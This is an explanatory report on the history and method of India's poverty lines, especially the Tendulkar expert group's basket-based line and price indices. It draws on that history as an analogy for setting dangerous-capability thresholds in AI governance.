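# Poverty lines built on consumption baskets, and what the Tendulkar method suggests for dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

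## What do a poverty line and a dangerous-capability threshold have in common?

A poverty line is the level of spending per person below which a household counts as poor. Governments use it to count poor people and decide who gets help. A dangerous-capability threshold, a newer idea from AI governance, is the level of ability at which an AI model's developer must add stronger safeguards or halt. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen. In 2009, an expert group led by the economist Suresh Tendulkar based India's poverty line on a basket of goods and services instead of a calorie requirement, and a similar approach might work for AI thresholds.

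A poverty line and a dangerous-capability threshold both draw a yes-or-no line through something that has no natural break. In their handbook on measuring poverty, Haughton and Khandker (2018) argue that well-being is a continuum and the choice of line is fairly arbitrary, so they doubt that a household climbing just over the line passes from misery to an adequate life. The Planning Commission's *Report of the Expert Group to Review the Methodology for Estimation* (2009), the Tendulkar group's report, recognizes that poverty has many dimensions, including nourishment, clothing, shelter, escape from avoidable disease, schooling and mobility. It still uses a single number because policy needs one, but calls that number an approximation that is unavoidably somewhat arbitrary.

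AI models improve gradually too, and at many things at once, but a company either releases a model or holds it back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, argues for setting thresholds before development starts, since decisions about safeguards otherwise become ad hoc. Another reason to set them early is that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

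An arbitrary line can still be useful, depending on its purpose. Haughton and Khandker point out that a line putting 60 percent of a country in poverty, or 2 percent, is little help to an official targeting food subsidies. They also think it usually makes sense to draw more than one line, such as one for the poor and another for the extremely poor.

### The terms of poverty measurement

Before drawing a line, someone has to decide what to measure. Income is usually defined as what a household consumes plus the change in its net worth, so a family that spends $3,000 in a year and ends it $1,000 richer had an income of $4,000. Consumption is only the first part, though it includes food the family grew itself. Haughton and Khandker label income "potential", meaning what a household could command, and consumption "achievement", meaning how it actually lives.

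Most low- and middle-income countries measure consumption and most rich ones measure income, according to the World Bank's *Behind the numbers*. The reasons are largely practical. Consumption is easier to recall than income and varies less from season to season. In a Vietnamese survey of 1992–93, each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest, reported earning less than it spent. People probably underreported their income, since otherwise the whole country was drawing down savings or going into debt in a boom year. They may have forgotten things they had sold, worried that the tax collector would find out, or not known how much their buffalo had gained in value. Consumption can also mislead, because a rich household that chooses to live simply will look poor.

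With a measure and a line, a statistician can compute the headcount ratio, the share of a population below the line. Placing the line is the hard part. One way is to start from a calorie norm, a required daily energy intake per person. India's older lines used 2,400 calories in the countryside and 2,100 in towns. An analyst can convert a norm into money by plotting calorie intake against spending and finding the spending at which households reach the norm. If f(y) is calorie intake at spending y and k is the norm, the poverty line is z = f⁻¹(k).

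This method is attractive because it needs no price data, but food intake depends on taste, physical work and the relative prices of different foods as well as on spending. Haughton and Khandker report a test by Ravallion and Bidani on Indonesian data from 1990. Setting the line by calorie intake made poverty look higher in the towns than in the countryside. Costing basic needs directly put rural poverty at more than twice the urban rate. The two methods gave similar national totals by design, so a reader who looked only at the total would have missed the problem.

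The cost-of-basic-needs method prices a bundle of goods, but it still starts from a calorie norm. Suppose the norm is 2,100 calories a day, and a fairly poor household gets 2,000 from rice, corn and eggs for 100 pesos. The same diet scaled up to the norm costs 105 pesos, and the analyst then adds an allowance for clothing, shelter and other needs. The Tendulkar group's poverty line basket instead consists of the goods and services that households at the border between poor and non-poor buy, whatever their calorie content.

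A price index measures how much more or less the same goods cost in another place or year, so one basket can be used for a whole country. An anchor is the accepted fact used to set the poverty line, such as an existing headcount ratio. Without an anchor, nobody can tell which households are at the line.

A basket line also tests whether a family could afford everything in the basket, whether or not the family buys it all. Because it tests ability, it is more like an AI threshold than it first appears.

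### The terms of AI measurement

A crude way to sort AI models is to set a compute threshold, a cut-off on the amount of calculation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

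Testers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to measure what AI models can do. Over time, a benchmark can become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, defines saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models from one another. For example, several leading models have scored above 90 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU scores. The missing scores are only weak evidence of saturation, because developers also skip tests for reasons of cost or marketing. A saturated benchmark can still be informative. If the test was valid, saturation means that models can now do the task, and a regulator would want to know that about a dangerous task.

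Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Household surveys have a similar problem. Vietnamese households reported that tobacco made up 1.7 percent of their spending in a 1993 survey and 3 percent in 1998, a rise that did not fit the tobacco companies' sales. Haughton and Khandker attribute it to the later questionnaire, which asked about tobacco in more detail. A low figure for smoking or for hacking skill may only reflect a survey or test that was not thorough enough.

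### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not how much harm to expect from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might forbid a system from raising the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

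The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore arrange the three kinds of threshold in a chain, with training compute as a proxy for capabilities and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Each step is closer to what people care about but harder to measure.

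Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to state first how much risk is too much. Companies should then build risk models, which trace the paths from an ability to a harm, and use them to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions should rest mainly on it. Compute serves as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role if estimates of AI risk became more reliable. That doesn't seem to have happened yet, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

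Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with risk thresholds because they are often described in terms of harm. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and uses that definition to classify capabilities. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes, the framework attaches no probability to this harm. Without one, nobody can work out whether a given model exceeds a limit on risk, so the framework sets a capability threshold and uses the potential harm to justify it.

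### The comparison to be tested

The comparison between the two fields has three parts. It is this report's own argument. The works cited here address either poverty or AI, and none of them connects the two.

| Poverty measurement | AI governance | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Training compute | A means, which may or may not produce the result |
| Calorie norm | One benchmark | A single indicator standing in for the whole |
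| Poverty line basket | Capability basket | Several things judged together |

"Capability basket" is a coinage for a set of tests or tasks judged together to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Of the pairs compared here, income and compute match least closely. Both measure means rather than results, and both can mislead in either direction. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute cut-off can miss a small model with harmful abilities while leaving evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to assess. But income is hard to measure in poor countries, which is one reason economists there prefer consumption. Compute, by contrast, is the easiest of the AI measures to obtain, which is why regulators keep using it.

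The calorie norm and the single benchmark are a closer match. The Tendulkar group dropped the calorie norm partly because calorie intake, as recorded in surveys, did not track nutritional outcomes well across states or over time. A benchmark could fail in the same way. It is useful only as long as its scores track the ability to do harm, and doing well on written virology questions is not the same as being competent in a laboratory.

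Most of the argument depends on the third pair. A basket should hold up better than a single indicator because no one item determines the whole line, so evaluators could drop a saturated test and keep the threshold. It is far from obvious that this works for AI. Prices convert rice and school fees into one sum of money, but there is no comparable way to add skill in virology to skill in hacking.

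### Absolute and relative lines

Poverty lines come in two kinds, and the choice between them matters for AI as well. An absolute line represents a fixed standard of living. The best-known example is the international line of $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, which the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) introduced. The Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into a common currency, took the median (Burkina Faso's $3.04), and rounded it. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, 811 million people live below the $3.00 line in 2026.

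A relative poverty line is a share of what other people have. The European Union sets its "at risk of poverty" line at 60 percent of each country's median disposable income, adjusted for household size. *Income needed to avoid poverty* (Yanatma, 2025) reports that 16.2 percent of EU residents, more than 72 million people, fell below it in 2024. If every income in Europe doubled, that percentage would not change. Eurostat's *At-risk-of-poverty rate* (2025) states that the indicator measures low income compared with other residents, which need not mean a low standard of living.

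An absolute threshold seems right for dangerous capabilities. A rule that flagged the top tenth of models would flag some even if every model were harmless, and it would clear a dangerous model once enough others had overtaken it. The requirements for making a pathogen do not depend on how capable the median model is. Still, the field uses some relative reasoning. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever other models already offer, the threshold rises as the field advances, much as Europe's poverty line rises with median income.

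Absolute lines move too, though less openly. In 2025 the World Bank raised its line by about 40 percent, far more than price changes explain, mainly because poor countries had improved their surveys and redrawn their own lines. Together with new price and survey data, the change added about 125 million people to the 2022 count of the extremely poor, although their lives had not changed.

Another, deeper reason to move the line is that what a fixed standard requires depends on surrounding conditions. The economist Amartya Sen, who uses "capability" for what a person is able to do and be, argued that the same capabilities require more goods in a richer society, since taking part in social life costs more there. Something similar should hold for AI if the aim is to keep risk fixed. As defences against cyberattacks improve, a more capable model could stay within the same risk limit, but if attackers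 grew more numerous, a less capable model would reach it. A capability threshold that never moved would therefore correspond to a different level of risk each year.

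## How did India set its poverty line before 2009, and was it ever an income line?

India's official poverty lines before 2009 were amounts of monthly spending per person, not income. Planners chose the amounts at which people ate, on average, as many calories as nutritionists thought they needed. They used data from 1973–74 and afterwards adjusted the amounts only for prices. Over the next thirty years diets changed, and people at the line no longer ate that many calories.

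### From Dandekar and Rath to Lakdawala

In 1962 a working group proposed a minimum of Rs 20 a month per person in the countryside and Rs 25 in towns, at 1960–61 prices. The group left out health and education, which it expected the state to provide. *Analysis of Changes in Food Consumption* (2005) traces the calorie norm to a 1971 study by the economists V. M. Dandekar and Nilakantha Rath, who used 2,250 calories a day and arrived at lower lines of Rs 15 in the countryside and Rs 22.50 in towns. *Poverty Lines in Theory and Practice* (Ravallion, 1998) lists them among the economists who derived a poverty line from the relation between calorie intake and spending.

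In 1977 the Planning Commission, the government body responsible for India's five-year plans, set up a task force under the economist Y. K. Alagh. Its 1979 report started from average daily needs of 2,435 calories in the countryside and 2,095 in towns, usually rounded to 2,400 and 2,100. Using a national household survey, the task force found that people reached these norms at Rs 49.09 a month in rural areas and Rs 56.64 in urban areas, at 1973–74 prices. The same norms applied in every state, according to *Tendulkar Committee Poverty Methodology* (2012), a minister's written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

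These sums were the total spending of people who ate 2,400 or 2,100 calories, so they covered clothing, fuel and whatever else those people bought, as well as food. Food made up about 80 percent of the basket, which left roughly Rs 10 of the rural line for everything else.

States disputed the resulting poverty counts, partly because central aid depended on them. In September 1989, the Planning Commission appointed a new expert group under the economist D. T. Lakdawala. One reason it gave was that poverty estimates were used to allocate funds (Planning Commission, 1993). The group kept Alagh's national lines so that counts would stay comparable over time, but split them into state lines that reflected local prices. To update the lines, it used the consumer price indices for agricultural labourers and industrial workers, reweighted to match what people near the line bought in 1973–74.

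The Lakdawala procedure raised the estimated national headcount ratio for 1987–88 from about 30 percent to about 39 percent. The calorie norm and the base-year lines had not changed, so the technical steps between a norm and a count can greatly affect the result. For 2004–05, the procedure gave lines of Rs 356.30 in rural areas and Rs 538.60 in urban areas, according to the Lok Sabha's *Estimates of Poverty* (2012), another ministerial answer.

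### The source of the income misreading

According to both ministerial answers, the Planning Commission "traditionally" defined the line by monthly consumption expenditure per person. Households in the underlying survey reported what they had consumed, so a family that earned little but spent its savings could be above the line.

The idea that the poverty line was an income line probably comes partly from a separate exercise, the "below poverty line" (BPL) census. The Planning Commission's estimates came from sample surveys, which can show how many people are poor but not which households should get help, so officials went door to door to identify those households. Alkire and Seth (2024) explain in *Identifying BPL Households* that a household identified as poor received a BPL card, which could bring subsidised food or help with housing, depending on the state.

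The first of these censuses, in 1992, did use income. The Ministry of Rural Development's 2002 letter to state governments, *Identification of Families Below Poverty Line for the Tenth Five year plan*, describes an "income" approach in 1992 and an "expenditure" approach in 1997. But the 1997 census also excluded some households outright, and a family income above Rs 20,000 a year seems to have been one of the grounds.

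The 2002 census replaced both approaches with a score. Investigators gave each rural household 0 to 4 points on each of 13 indicators, such as landholding, type of house and items of clothing per person. The form included monthly income, but its instructions excluded it from the total.

India therefore used an income cut-off in the 1992 census, but not for its official poverty line. The Ministry of Rural Development warned that estimating poverty and identifying the poor are "not one and the same", but it linked the two. States used scores to identify the poor and could choose their own cut-offs, provided that the number of people they identified did not exceed the Planning Commission's estimate for the state, which was based on the spending line. An expert group had recommended leeway of 10 percent, but the final guidelines omitted it.

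### Why the calorie anchor drifted

An invented example shows how a poverty line can stop matching its calorie norm. Suppose that in the base year a person who spends y rupees a month eats 1,400 + 20y calories a day. With a norm of 2,400 calories a day, the poverty line is Rs 50 a month.

Twenty years later, all prices are ten times higher. People also eat 200 fewer calories at any given level of real spending, because their work is lighter and they now spend some of their food money on bus fares and schoolbooks. If y is spending in base-year rupees, intake is now 1,200 + 20y calories.

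One official updates the old poverty line for prices and gets Rs 500, a level of spending at which people now eat 2,200 calories. Another starts from the 2,400-calorie norm and finds that people now reach it at 60 base-year rupees, or Rs 600 at current prices. If 28 of a village's 100 people spend less than Rs 500 and 45 spend less than Rs 600, the officials will report poverty rates of 28 and 45 percent. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but their rates differ because the first held purchasing power constant and the second held calories constant.

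India followed the first official. As Deaton and Drèze (2009), in *Food and Nutrition in India*, explain, every official calculation after the original one kept the lines fixed in real terms. *Engel curve method for measuring poverty* (2008) likewise finds that people at the line in later years no longer met the calorie requirement that had defined it. The gap became very large:

| Rural India | 1983 | 2004–05 |
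|---|---|---|
| Share below the official poverty line | 46% | 28% |
| Share in households below 2,400 calories per person | about two-thirds | about four-fifths |
| Average calories per person per day | 2,240 | 2,047 |

Real spending per person in rural India rose by about 27 percent over the same period. That figure relies on the price index for agricultural labourers, which probably understated inflation, so the true rise was likely smaller. Even so, Deaton and Drèze found that calorie intake had fallen at all levels of real spending. Rural people ate 295 fewer calories a day from cereals and made up only part of the loss with other foods.

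Poverty estimates based on calorie norms also differed. Bageshree, in *Calorie intake criterion puts 50 per cent Indians below poverty line*, reported that a committee under N. C. Saxena used a calorie criterion and classed half the population as poor. That was nearly double the official count, but far less than the three-quarters or more of Indians who lived in households with calorie intake below the norms in 2004–05.

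Calorie data alone cannot show which of the two officials is closer to the truth, because that depends on why people eat less. If they need less food, the second official will count people who are no worse off than before as poor. If the cost of fuel or medical treatment has left them less to spend on food, the first official will miss hardship.

Deaton and Drèze lean towards the explanation that people needed fewer calories. Physical work had become lighter, and better sanitation and health may have helped people retain more of what they ate. They call this a plausible hypothesis that still needs a lot of work, and other economists put more weight on food prices. Deaton and Drèze also reject the idea that Indians were well fed. Between 1998–99 and 2005–06, the share of children under about three who were underweight barely changed, from 47 to 46 percent. The calorie norm had stopped tracking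 what people cared about, which is a different problem from a saturated benchmark hitting its ceiling.

Re-deriving the line from the calorie norm every few years can fail badly too. Haughton and Khandker report that when researchers did this in Vietnam in 1998, using 2,100 calories, they found more poverty than in 1993, although the economy had grown by about 9 percent a year. Food prices had risen by 70 percent and other prices by only 25 percent, so people had shifted their spending away from food and reached 2,100 calories only at a much higher budget. When researchers instead priced the 1993 basket at 1998 prices, they found that poverty had fallen from 58 to 37 percent.

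The error can also go the other way. Ravallion cites a case from Bangladesh in which the calorie-based urban line fell between 1985 and 1988 even though prices generally rose. If people switch to cheaper calories when prices rise, they can meet the calorie norm on less money while living worse.

Indonesia's official method is closer to the second official's, since it recalculates the cost of 2,100 calories each year and adds a small allowance for other needs. The World Bank describes the resulting lines as "weakly relative" because the standard they represent tends to rise over time. As a result, the official count understates any fall in poverty.

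### One norm, different living standards

The same problem arises between places, because better-off people tend to buy more expensive calories. In Vietnam in 1992–93, the richest fifth paid 1.38 dong per calorie and the poorest fifth 0.68. If townspeople eat rice and meat while villagers eat cassava, townspeople spend more to reach 2,100 calories, so a calorie-based line will be higher in town even if the cost of living is the same.

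Ravallion doubts that differences in local tastes justify this. If people in towns choose less food and more clothing at the same prices and real income, he finds it hard to see why that makes them poorer. Many urban jobs also take less energy than farm work, so lower food intake is no sign of hardship.

The Indonesian test mentioned earlier shows how much this matters. Ravallion and Bidani, in *How robust is a poverty profile?*, compared lines based on calorie intake with lines based on the local price of a basic bundle of goods, and got these poverty rates:

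| Indonesia, 1990 | Calorie method | Basic-needs method |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 16.8% | 10.7% |
| Rural | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| National | 15.1% | 19.6% |

In Indonesia, the calorie method put the urban poverty line at 20,614 rupiah a month and the rural line at 13,295, a gap of 55 percent. Ravallion and van de Walle, in *Cost of living differences between urban and rural areas in Indonesia*, estimated that living in town cost only about 10 percent more. Most of the gap therefore reflected a higher standard of living at the urban line, and using the calorie figures to allocate anti-poverty money would have sent it to the wrong places.

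Ravallion and Bidani also found virtually zero correlation between the two methods' rankings of Indonesia's regions. Changing the composition of the basic-needs bundle, however, had fairly little effect on that method's results. For ranking regions, how economists converted basic needs into a sum of money mattered more than what they put in the bundle, which they had debated at length.

Two features of India's method reduced this problem. The rural calorie norm was 300 calories higher than the urban one, which raised the rural line and narrowed the gap. India also derived its lines nationally, so a state did not get a higher line because its residents had expensive tastes. But rural and urban Indians still had different baskets, and nothing guaranteed that the two represented the same standard of living.

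### Three criticisms of the old lines

The Planning Commission's 2009 report sets out critics' three main complaints about the official lines. The most basic was that the baskets dated from 1973–74. By 2004–05, food had fallen to less than 65 percent of spending near the poverty line, but the price adjustment still gave it a weight of 80 percent. Rural people had also shifted from cereals towards foods whose prices had risen faster, so an index based on the old diet understated the increase in what they paid.

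Critics also objected to the price indices. The economist Angus Deaton showed that the index for agricultural labourers understated rural inflation, which kept the rural line too low and left some of the rural poor uncounted. In certain large states, the official figures implied a higher poverty rate in towns than in the countryside, which few people believed.

The urban line was 15 percent above the rural one in 1973–74 and 51 percent above it in 2004–05. The calorie norms had not changed, so the widening came from the price adjustment. Urban prices may have risen somewhat faster than rural prices, but Deaton's finding suggests that a good part of the gap was an error.

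The remaining complaint was about health and schooling, which the state was assumed to supply when the old lines were set. The base-year baskets included what households then spent on them, but the updates did not allow for their growing share of household budgets. In 1973–74, only about 40 percent of rural children aged 5 to 14 went to school. By 2004–05, about 75 percent of children in rural households near the poverty line did. A family that had started paying for school and doctors could spend enough to clear the official line and still have less left for food than was assumed when the line was set.

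## How did the Tendulkar group build its line?

The Tendulkar group started from the existing official estimate that 25.7 percent of urban Indians were poor in 2004–05. People at that point in the urban distribution spent Rs 578.80 a month each, and the group used what that money bought as the standard for the whole country. Most of the remaining work was adjusting for price differences, since the same standard of living costs different amounts in Kerala and Bihar, or in a city and a village. The group also checked whether households at the line could pay for enough food, schooling and health care.

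### The choice of anchor

The Planning Commission appointed the group in December 2005 and received its report four years later. Since any line would be partly arbitrary, the members looked for a figure that people already accepted. The official poverty rates were 28.3 percent in rural areas and 25.7 percent in urban areas. Critics had attacked the rural figure as far too low, but the urban one was less controversial. The group also argued that the urban line was a more suitable standard for everyone because people generally regard urban living standards as better than rural ones.

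*Towards new poverty lines for India* (2010), which presents the calculations prepared for the group, describes an exercise that "begins by accepting" the official estimate of urban poverty. Critics objected to using this estimate as the anchor, but it gave the group a starting point that few people disputed. A regulator could similarly anchor an AI threshold to a reference model that experts already consider borderline dangerous.

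The anchor still derives from a calorie norm, because the 25.7 percent were the people below the old urban line, which officials had first set by calories. According to an article in The Hindu, the Tendulkar group did not really abandon calorie norms, since it took the urban basket as given. This is true of the line's origin, but no later step in the procedure uses calories, so officials can update the line without counting them.

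### From a headcount to a sum of money

To turn 25.7 percent into a poverty line in rupees, the group had to choose between two versions of the same survey. The first used a uniform recall period, in which households reported everything they had consumed in the past 30 days. The second used a mixed recall period, which kept the 30 days for most things but covered the past year for things people buy rarely (clothing, footwear, durable goods, education and hospital care).

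A longer recall period raises the measured spending of most poor families. Suppose each family buys Rs 600 of clothes once a year. If a survey asks about the past 30 days, about one family in twelve will report the whole Rs 600 and the rest will report nothing. If it asks about the past year, every family will report Rs 600, or Rs 50 a month.

In the Press Information Bureau's *Poverty Estimates for 2004-05* (2007), the government applied the old official lines to both versions:

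| Share below the old lines, 2004–05 | Uniform recall | Mixed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 28.3% | 21.8% |
| Urban | 25.7% | 21.7% |
| All India | 27.5% | 21.8% |

The two national figures differ by about 63 million people only because they use different recall periods for five kinds of purchase. The poverty lines and the year are the same.

The group preferred mixed recall, partly because it captured poor households' rare purchases better and partly because the survey office had decided to use it in future. Keeping the old urban line of Rs 538.60 would then have cut urban poverty to 21.7 percent only because the recall method had changed. So the group kept the urban headcount at 25.7 percent and adjusted the line to match. If F(y) is the share of urban people who spend less than y under mixed recall, the line z solves F(z) = 0.257, which gives Rs 578.80. The calculation has the same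 form as the calorie method, z = f⁻¹(k), with a headcount in place of the calorie norm.

The urban line thus rose by about Rs 40, while the number of urban poor did not change. The economist Himanshu (2011) wrote in *Poverty Lines and Poor Minds* that the urban line "remained the same", but this is true only of the headcount.

### What was in the basket

The group published what people in the spending class around Rs 578.80 in urban India spent on each part of the basket (the small discrepancies come from rounding):

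| Item | Rs per person per month | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 312.1 | 53.9% |
| Fuel and light | 70.4 | 12.2% |
| Clothing and footwear | 44.3 | 7.7% |
| Medical care | 24.8 | 4.3% |
| Education | 18.5 | 3.2% |
| Tobacco and other intoxicants | 12.6 | 2.2% |
| Entertainment, toiletries, durables and other | 65.6 | 11.3% |
| Rent and transport | 30.7 | 5.3% |
| Total | 578.8 | 100% |

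The basket reflects what people near the cut-off actually spent, so it differs from any list of needs a committee would write. It contains more tobacco and other intoxicants (Rs 12.60) than fresh fruit (Rs 8.20), and only Rs 4.30 a month for hospital care. The group inherited a cut-off, derived the basket from spending at that level, and then tested the result against needs. A later expert group under C. Rangarajan started from needs for much of its line. According to The Hindu, that group set requirements for food and for essentials such as schooling and rent, and relied on observed behaviour only for the rest.

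The group used the purchasing power of Rs 578.80 in urban India as its standard, so a household exactly at the line would have stayed there if it had bought fruit instead of tobacco. The report does not list quantities of goods, though the word "basket" suggests that it does.

The Tendulkar group dropped the separate rural basket and used the urban one for both villages and towns. Villagers now counted as poor if they could not afford, at village prices, the living standard of a townsperson at the urban poverty line. This made price comparisons between places much more important.

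### How the price index works

Comparing prices between two places is simple if people buy only one good, but with several goods the result depends on whose purchases provide the weights.

Suppose people buy just two goods, and the statistician wants to know how expensive a state is compared with India as a whole.

| | All-India price | All-India quantity | State price | State quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
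| Good A | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Good B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 4 |

A Laspeyres index compares what the all-India quantities cost in the two places. Those quantities cost 10 × 12 + 2 × 18 = 156 at state prices and 10 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 140 at all-India prices. The index is 156/140, or 1.114, so the state looks 11.4 percent more expensive.

A Paasche index uses the state's own quantities instead. Those quantities cost 8 × 12 + 4 × 18 = 168 at state prices and 8 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 160 at all-India prices. The index is therefore 168/160 = 1.05, which makes the state look only 5 percent more expensive.

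Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, calls the two formulas equally plausible and shows that the Laspeyres index is normally higher, because people buy less of whatever is relatively expensive where they live. In the example, people in the state buy less of good A, which costs more there, and more of good B, which costs less. The all-India quantities don't reflect this adjustment, so using them makes the state look more expensive.

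The Fisher index, which the Tendulkar group used, is the geometric mean of the two:

P(Fisher) = √(P(Laspeyres) × P(Paasche)) = √(1.114 × 1.05) ≈ 1.082

The all-India urban line, excluding rent and transport, was about Rs 548. Adjusting it with the Fisher index gives about Rs 593 for this state. The Laspeyres index alone would have given Rs 611 and the Paasche index Rs 575, a difference large enough to change whether many people count as poor.

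An average has another advantage for comparing places. India's prices relative to the state's should be the inverse of the state's prices relative to India's. The Laspeyres index fails this test. With India as the base, it puts the state's prices 11.4 percent above India's. With the state as the base, it should then put India's prices 10.3 percent below the state's, but it puts them only 4.8 percent below. The Fisher index is 1.082 in one direction and 1/1.082 in the other, so the choice of base does not matter.

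Both indices can also use budget shares instead of quantities. In the example, people across India spend 100 of their 140 rupees on good A and 40 on good B. The price ratios are 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B, so the index is (100/140) × 1.2 + (40/140) × 0.9 = 1.114, the same as before. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Price index theory* recommends this form where quantities are hard to observe or define, and gives education as an example. The Tendulkar group needed it because the schooling a family buys can't be counted in units.

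### Finding the prices

India had no general consumer price index for the countryside or the towns, let alone one for people near the poverty line. The group therefore took most of its prices from the same household survey it used to count the poor. Families had reported how much of each item they consumed and how much they spent on it. The group divided spending by quantity to get a unit value, which it used as an approximate price. In *Price trends in India and their implications for measuring poverty*, Deaton had already used unit values for food to check the official price indices.

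For each item, the group took the median unit value in each state, separately for rural and urban areas, so that a few extreme answers would not distort the result. It combined ration-shop and market purchases of rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene. If fewer than six households in an area had reported a price, it treated the price as missing. To find errors, it flagged any item whose median was over 100 times higher in one state than in another. Some of these gaps came from misplaced decimal points, which the group corrected. For instance, it divided the price of coal in urban Gujarat by 10 and the price of knitting wool in urban Sikkim by 1,000.

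The survey gave both quantities and values for 187 items. The group dropped 11 on which people spent almost nothing, including ice, snuff and barley, and sorted the remaining 176 into 15 groups such as cereals, vegetables, fuel and footwear. It calculated a Fisher index for each. It then added eight more indices from other sources:

- one for education, using the median cost per child in school
- two for health, using the median cost of an outpatient treatment and of a hospital stay
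- five for entertainment, toiletries, durables, other goods and other services, using price data from the government's Labour Bureau.

Finally, the group combined all 23 indices into one for each state, weighting them by the budget shares of people near the poverty line. The Laspeyres half of the combined index used all-India shares, and the Paasche half used the state's own.

Only these final weights on the 15 groups came from people near the line. Within each group, the quantities were averages for the whole population, including the rich. So the index gave cereals the importance they had for a borderline household, but weighted rice against wheat according to what the average household bought. This probably matters little for cereals and more for groups such as clothing, where rich and poor buy quite different things.

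A more serious weakness of unit values is that a change in quality or in the mix of products can badly distort them, which is why the Australian Bureau of Statistics generally advises against using them as prices. If people in one state buy better rice, their unit value for rice is higher even if every grade costs the same as elsewhere, and the state's poverty line ends up too high. The cost of schooling has the same problem, since parents who choose an expensive school look like parents who face high prices. The Planning Commission report acknowledges the problem with quality but concludes that the gains outweigh it. The old price indices had outdated weights and covered few of the north-eastern states, and splitting purchases into 176 items at least limits how much quality can vary within each one.

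### Rent, transport and a circular problem

The group found no suitable price data for rent and transport, so it left them out of the index and used what people actually spent on them. If people near the line in the example state spend 10 percent of their budget on rent and transport, then Rs 593 covers the other 90 percent and the full line is about Rs 659. Using actual spending was practical, but it treats what people pay as what they need. Where poor people walk to work because they cannot afford the bus, the line allows them little for bus fares.

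To get a state's rural line, the group removed rent and transport from the state's urban line and adjusted the rest for the difference between urban and rural prices in that state. It then added what rural people near the line spent on rent and transport.

This creates a circular problem, because the line depends on the budget shares of people near it, and those people can't be identified without a line. The group therefore began with a provisional line for each state, using only the 15 indices from the main survey. It then took the budget shares of the survey's published spending class that contained this line and used them to calculate the full index and a new line. If the new line fell into a different class, the group repeated the calculation with that class's shares.

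In an example with invented numbers, a provisional line of Rs 560 falls in the class from Rs 500 to Rs 580. The shares for that class produce a line of Rs 590, which falls in the next class up. The shares for the higher class produce a line of Rs 594, which is in the same class, so the calculation stops.

### The new lines and headcounts

Once each state had its lines, the group calculated the share of people below them and averaged the state shares, weighted by population. The urban shares did not average exactly 25.7 percent, so the group scaled them until they did.

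The average rural poverty rate came to 41.8 percent. To find a national rural line, the group used the same step it had started with and looked up the level of spending below which 41.8 percent of rural Indians fell, which was Rs 446.68. The group therefore derived this well-known figure from the state lines, without pricing a national rural basket.

| 2004–05 | Old line | New line | Old headcount | New headcount |
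|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | Rs 356.30 | Rs 446.68 | 28.3% | 41.8% |
| Urban | Rs 538.60 | Rs 578.80 | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| All India | | | 27.5% | 37.2% |

The new method added about 105 million people to the count of the poor, all of them rural. The group warned readers not to treat the new headcounts and earlier official ones as a single series, because the baskets and price indices were different.

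Much of the change came from correcting the gap between rural and urban prices. The clearest case is Andhra Pradesh, where the old urban line was 85 percent above the rural line and officials counted 28 percent of townspeople but only 11.2 percent of villagers as poor. Under the new method, the urban line was 30 percent above the rural line, and the poverty rates became 23.4 percent in towns and 32.3 percent in villages. The number of states with higher poverty rates in towns than in villages fell from eleven, counting Delhi, to one, Meghalaya.

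Estimates for the north-eastern states also changed a great deal. Officials had previously given seven of them Assam's rural poverty rate of 22.3 percent because they lacked price data. Once these states had their own lines, their rural rates ranged from 10 percent in Nagaland to 44.5 percent in Tripura. Rural poverty came out lower than in the earlier official estimates in Nagaland, Meghalaya and Uttarakhand (from 40.8 to 35.1 percent in Uttarakhand). The group was therefore not quite right to write that it came out higher in every state.

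The group also applied its method to 1993–94 and found that 45.3 percent of Indians had been poor, compared with 36 percent in the official estimates. Over the next eleven years, poverty fell by 8.1 percentage points on the new method and by 8.5 on the old one. The choice of method changed the estimated level of poverty much more than the trend. An economist would see poverty falling under either method, but the choice matters more to an official deciding how many people qualify for food subsidies, or to a regulator deciding whether a particular AI model is over the line.

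### Checking the line against needs

The group had given up the calorie norm, so it needed another reason to believe that people at its line could live decently. It compared their spending on food, education and health with what it called normative spending, an estimate of how much they ought to need. This external validation checked the line against outcomes that had not been used to draw it.

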